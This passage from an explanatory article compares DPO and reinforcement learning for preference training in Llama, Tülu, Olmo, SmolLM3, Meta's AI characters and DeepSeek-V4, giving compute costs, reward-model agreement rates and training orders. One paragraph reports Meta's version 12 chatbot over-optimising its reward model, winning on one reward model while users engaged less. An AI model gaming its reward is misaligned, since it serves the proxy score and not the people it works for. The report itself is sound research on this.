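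On Meta's held-out comparisons of helpfulness, its own reward model agreed with the annotators 63.2% of the time. Two public reward models agreed with them 53.8% and 52.8% of the time, barely better than guessing, and GPT-4 reached 58.6% when asked to choose the better answer. Meta's reward model was trained on data from the same annotation programme, which probably explains part of its lead.

Up to the fourth version of Llama 2's chat model, Meta used only *rejection sampling*, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and developers fine-tune it on the one that the reward model scores highest. The third version learned only from the second version's answers and got worse at writing rhymes. Meta fixed this by mixing in the best answers from all earlier versions. After the fourth version, it added PPO. Each PPO iteration on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds,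 so a run of 200 to 400 iterations would have taken 18 to 37 hours.

Developers' first comparisons of DPO with RL, after DPO appeared in 2023, were inconclusive. Lambert's Interconnects newsletter post *Do we need RL for RLHF?* describes two. The developers of Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, chose an online RL method after a preliminary DPO run brought no significant improvement. But their starting model had already had a form of offline preference training, so DPO may have had little left to add. Nvidia found a slight advantage for PPO, but it used a DPO learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶, compared with about 5 × 10⁻⁷ in more successful DPO runs of the time.

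Meta switched to DPO for Llama 3 because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it needed less compute than PPO for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval. Meta published no PPO scores with this explanation, so readers can't judge how large the difference was or how carefully Meta tuned PPO.

Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds, collecting new human comparisons and running DPO in each. DPO used mainly the newest batches, which compared answers from the best models of earlier rounds, so the pairs stayed fairly close to what the policy would write. Although Meta used DPO instead of PPO, it still trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and used it to select the best of 10 to 30 answers per prompt for supervised fine-tuning.

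Meta had to modify DPO to make it stable. It left formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, out of the loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected completion, so the loss would otherwise push their probabilities both up and down, which Meta suspected caused some models to repeat themselves or stop abruptly. Meta also added 0.2 times the negative log-probability of the chosen completion to the loss, which penalises lowering that completion's probability. For example, log-ratios of −1 for the chosen completion and −6 for the rejected one give the same DPO loss as +2 and −3, but the extra term is 0.6 higher, assuming it isn't scaled by length.

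### Tülu 3: DPO alongside a working RL system

For the main comparison in *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2 trained a reward model on a DPO dataset and ran PPO on the same prompts. PPO scored slightly lower than DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. PPO therefore used about 14 times as much machine time.

The developers trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and they acknowledge that more tuning or compute might have improved PPO. They had put more work into DPO, which seems to have been necessary. In an earlier experiment with UltraFeedback, the starting model had an average score of 55.7. Ordinary DPO scored 55.2, and PPO scored 54.5 and 55.5 in two settings. A variant of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the completion's length scored between 46.8 and 57.3 in six settings, only two of which beat the starting model. If the developers had tried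 only two of those six settings, chosen at random, there would have been a 40% chance that neither beat it.

Preference pairs that included the model's own answers worked better than pairs written entirely by other models. In the pairs that Ai2 labelled on-policy, one answer came from the instruction-tuned Tülu model and the other from a different model. These pairs make up 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs, or about 7%, in the final dataset for the 8-billion-parameter model.

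After DPO, Ai2 used PPO on mathematics problems and precise instructions, where a program could check the answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the DPO stage took 80 GPU-hours and the PPO stage took 520. Adding a reward model's scores to the program's checks gave worse results, apparently because the scores were noisy. Doing DPO first helped, even though PPO reached the same training reward when it started from the instruction-tuned model. That model had to move further from its starting point, and stronger starting models usually did better on test questions.

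### Olmo 3 and SmolLM3

Ai2 kept the same order of stages in its next models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes DPO followed by RL on checkable tasks, and notes that the 32-billion-parameter version needed no reward model because GRPO had replaced PPO. Tülu 3's final RL stage had used the reward model to initialise PPO's value model, which GRPO does not have.

*Olmo 3* (2025) also puts preference training before RL, but its preference pairs come from two Qwen models, through delta learning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, gives the full order of training. Both variants of the model start from a version fine-tuned on written-out reasoning. The Think variant then goes through DPO and RL, while the Instruct variant has another round of instruction tuning before its own DPO and RL. The RL stages cover general chat, mathematics, code and precise instructions.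 According to *Olmo 3*, programs check many of the answers, but a language model scores the chat answers.

Generating completions took most of the time and energy in Olmo 3's RL, but preparing data for the offline stages also took a lot of compute, which is easy to overlook. Ai2 used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to produce data for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and to remove RL prompts that the model already solved too often to learn much from. The reported total isn't broken down by stage. Fine-tuning probably accounts for most of it, since *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that it used 2.1 million examples, compared with 150,000 pairs for DPO. *Alignment Pretraining* copied Olmo 3's fine-tuning and DPO stages for its own models and left RL for future work, which is a small sign that the offline stages are easier to reproduce.

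Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a small open model, on preference pairs from the same two Qwen models. Lambert reports that the two teams chose this pairing independently, and recommends that most practitioners start with synthetic pairs and DPO or a similar method. Two teams making the same choice is mild evidence that the recipe is practical, but it doesn't show that RL on preferences would have produced worse models.

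### Meta's AI characters: from online DPO to GRPO

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from Llama 3.1 70B, they developed 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Each development cycle included supervised fine-tuning, DPO and online RL. They used DPO only to fix urgent safety and style problems quickly. To make conversations more engaging, they relied mainly on RL against a reward model built from the same base model as the policy.

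Nie and colleagues first used online DPO in the RL stage. They later trained one model with online DPO and another with GRPO, from the same checkpoint and data, and assigned users to them at random. *Engagement breadth*, a measure of how regularly people used the characters, was 1.52% higher with GRPO. They suggest that GRPO did better because it learns from the scores of all the sampled answers. The test compared only one trained model per method, so run-to-run variance could explain some of the gap.

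Fresher prompts made a bigger difference. Each RL prompt was an unfinished conversation, with some messages written by an earlier version of the chatbot. Training on conversations with the latest model instead of older models raised engagement breadth by 1.6% and *engagement depth*, the amount of activity per active user, by 10.6%. In both cases, the policy wrote its own final replies, so stale prompts can still hurt RL even when the completions are fresh. The team also favoured prompts on which the model's replies scored poorly or had high reward variance.

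The project also gives some of the clearest evidence of how quickly a reward model goes out of date. The table shows how often reward models agreed with annotators on four batches of preference data from 2024. Each model had trained on all the data up to the date in its row.

| Reward model's latest data | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
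| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

On batches newer than their training data, the reward models agreed with annotators 56% to 62% of the time, even when the batch was only about a month newer. Training on the new batch raised agreement to between 72% and 74%. Agreement was lower on conversations that the annotators themselves held with the chatbot, where the September reward model's agreement fell from 60.8% on its own batch to about 50% on later ones. The annotation guidelines changed little, but the prompts and the product may have changed along with the policy, so policy drift may not explain the whole drop.

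Version 12 of Meta's chatbot was over-optimised. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% typically for successful versions. Another reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Among real users, engagement breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

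Engagement is also a narrow goal. The seventh version scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 68.0% for Meta's standard model of the same size. GRPO's advantage in this project may not carry over to models that people use mainly for work.

### DeepSeek-V4: the policy as its own judge

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a recipe with neither a DPO stage nor a conventional reward model. DeepSeek uses supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO to train more than ten specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming. Programs check the answers where possible. For other tasks, the policy itself judges the answers using *rubrics* (written criteria for a good answer), and RL trains it to both answer and judge better.

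The judge and the policy therefore come from the same model, and the judge changes as the policy does. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, but it gives no measured comparison with a conventional reward model to support these claims. A policy that judges its own outputs may also miss errors that come from what it has learned incorrectly, which is also a risk with the self-labelling methods for refreshing reward models.

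DeepSeek then combines the specialists into one model through *on-policy distillation*. The combined model writes its own answers, and training brings its token probabilities closer to those of the specialists by minimising

L = Σ_i w_i · KL(π ‖ π_i)

where π_i is a specialist and w_i its weight. This replaced a stage of RL on mixed tasks. The completions are on-policy, but the model learns from probabilities at every token instead of one score for a whole answer.

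Earlier systems usually estimated the KL divergence from the one token that the model sampled at each position. DeepSeek instead calculates the exact value over its whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, because the one-token estimate is noisy and often makes training unstable. Suppose the model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the specialist gives each 0.5. The exact divergence is 0.37. The one-token estimate is 0.59 nine times out of ten and −1.61 otherwise, so it averages 0.37 but has a standard deviation of 0.66. Calculating the exact value for more than ten very large specialists required special software to load their parameters and reconstruct their probabilities when needed.

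The table summarises how each developer trained on preferences.

| Model | Training method | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | PPO | Reward model trained on human comparisons |
| Llama 2 | Rejection sampling, later with PPO | Two reward models, for helpfulness and safety |
| Llama 3 | Rejection sampling and DPO, in six rounds | Human comparisons for DPO, a reward model for rejection sampling |
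| Tülu 3 | DPO | GPT-4o |
| Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 | DPO or a similar method; Olmo 3 also had RL on general chat | None needed for the pairs, since the stronger model's answer counts as better; a language model for Olmo 3's RL on chat |
| Meta's AI characters | A little DPO, then online DPO and later GRPO | Reward model trained on human comparisons |
| DeepSeek-V4 | GRPO, then distillation | The policy itself, using rubrics |

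### Does an existing RL system make preference RL cheap?

A lab that trains reasoning models with RL already has a generation engine, a trainer and engineers who know how to run them. Using the same system for preferences should cost little extra, which would weaken the case for DPO as the simpler option. The two 2026 reports fit this argument, since Meta and DeepSeek both moved to GRPO for tasks without checkable answers. Ai2's choices fit it only in part. Ai2 used DPO on preference pairs in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, even though it had an RL system that could train a 405-billion-parameter model. However, Olmo 3's RL also covered general chat, which includes answers that no program can check.

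The argument accounts for the work of building an RL system but not for the compute needed to run it. If each machine in the Tülu 3 comparison had eight GPUs, the PPO run on preferences took about 450 GPU-hours and the DPO run about 32. RL on checkable tasks took 520 GPU-hours for the same size of model, so adding PPO on preferences would have nearly doubled the RL compute. GRPO would reduce this extra compute. The extra compute would also matter less to a lab that uses far more on RL for reasoning.

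Preference RL also needs a source of rewards. Unlike a program that checks mathematics answers, a reward model can go out of date, so Nie and colleagues had to keep collecting human judgements and retraining theirs. Meta's choice of RL may therefore depend as much on its steady supply of conversations and annotations as on its RL system. DeepSeek's approach needs fewer annotations, but it uses extra computing time because the policy judges answers as well as generating them.

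An existing RL system can also improve DPO, because its generation engine can produce new answers for preference pairs, which makes semi-online DPO easier to run. A lab that already does RL for reasoning can therefore run either method more easily. Two reports from 2026 are too few to show that labs with such systems generally abandon DPO.

### Unpublished comparisons

Developers' private claims for RL have been stronger than most published results. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 newsletter post, Lambert wrote that people had suggested in many off-the-record conversations that PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average", though without agreeing on which tests the figure referred to. Ivison and colleagues, including Lambert, set out partly to test such claims and found a much smaller lead for PPO. Industry labs may have had better reward models or fresher preference data,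 or they may have tuned DPO poorly. Outsiders can't tell whether any of these explains the difference without the labs' data and settings.

Published reports are also selective, because they mostly describe how successful models were trained. If half of a developer's PPO runs collapsed, a report on the best run could look the same as one from a developer whose runs never failed. Nie and colleagues, unusually, describe a failure after release in their account of version 12, but they don't report how many training runs failed. Most closed labs publish too little about their preference training for outsiders to know which method they use, let alone what they tried first.
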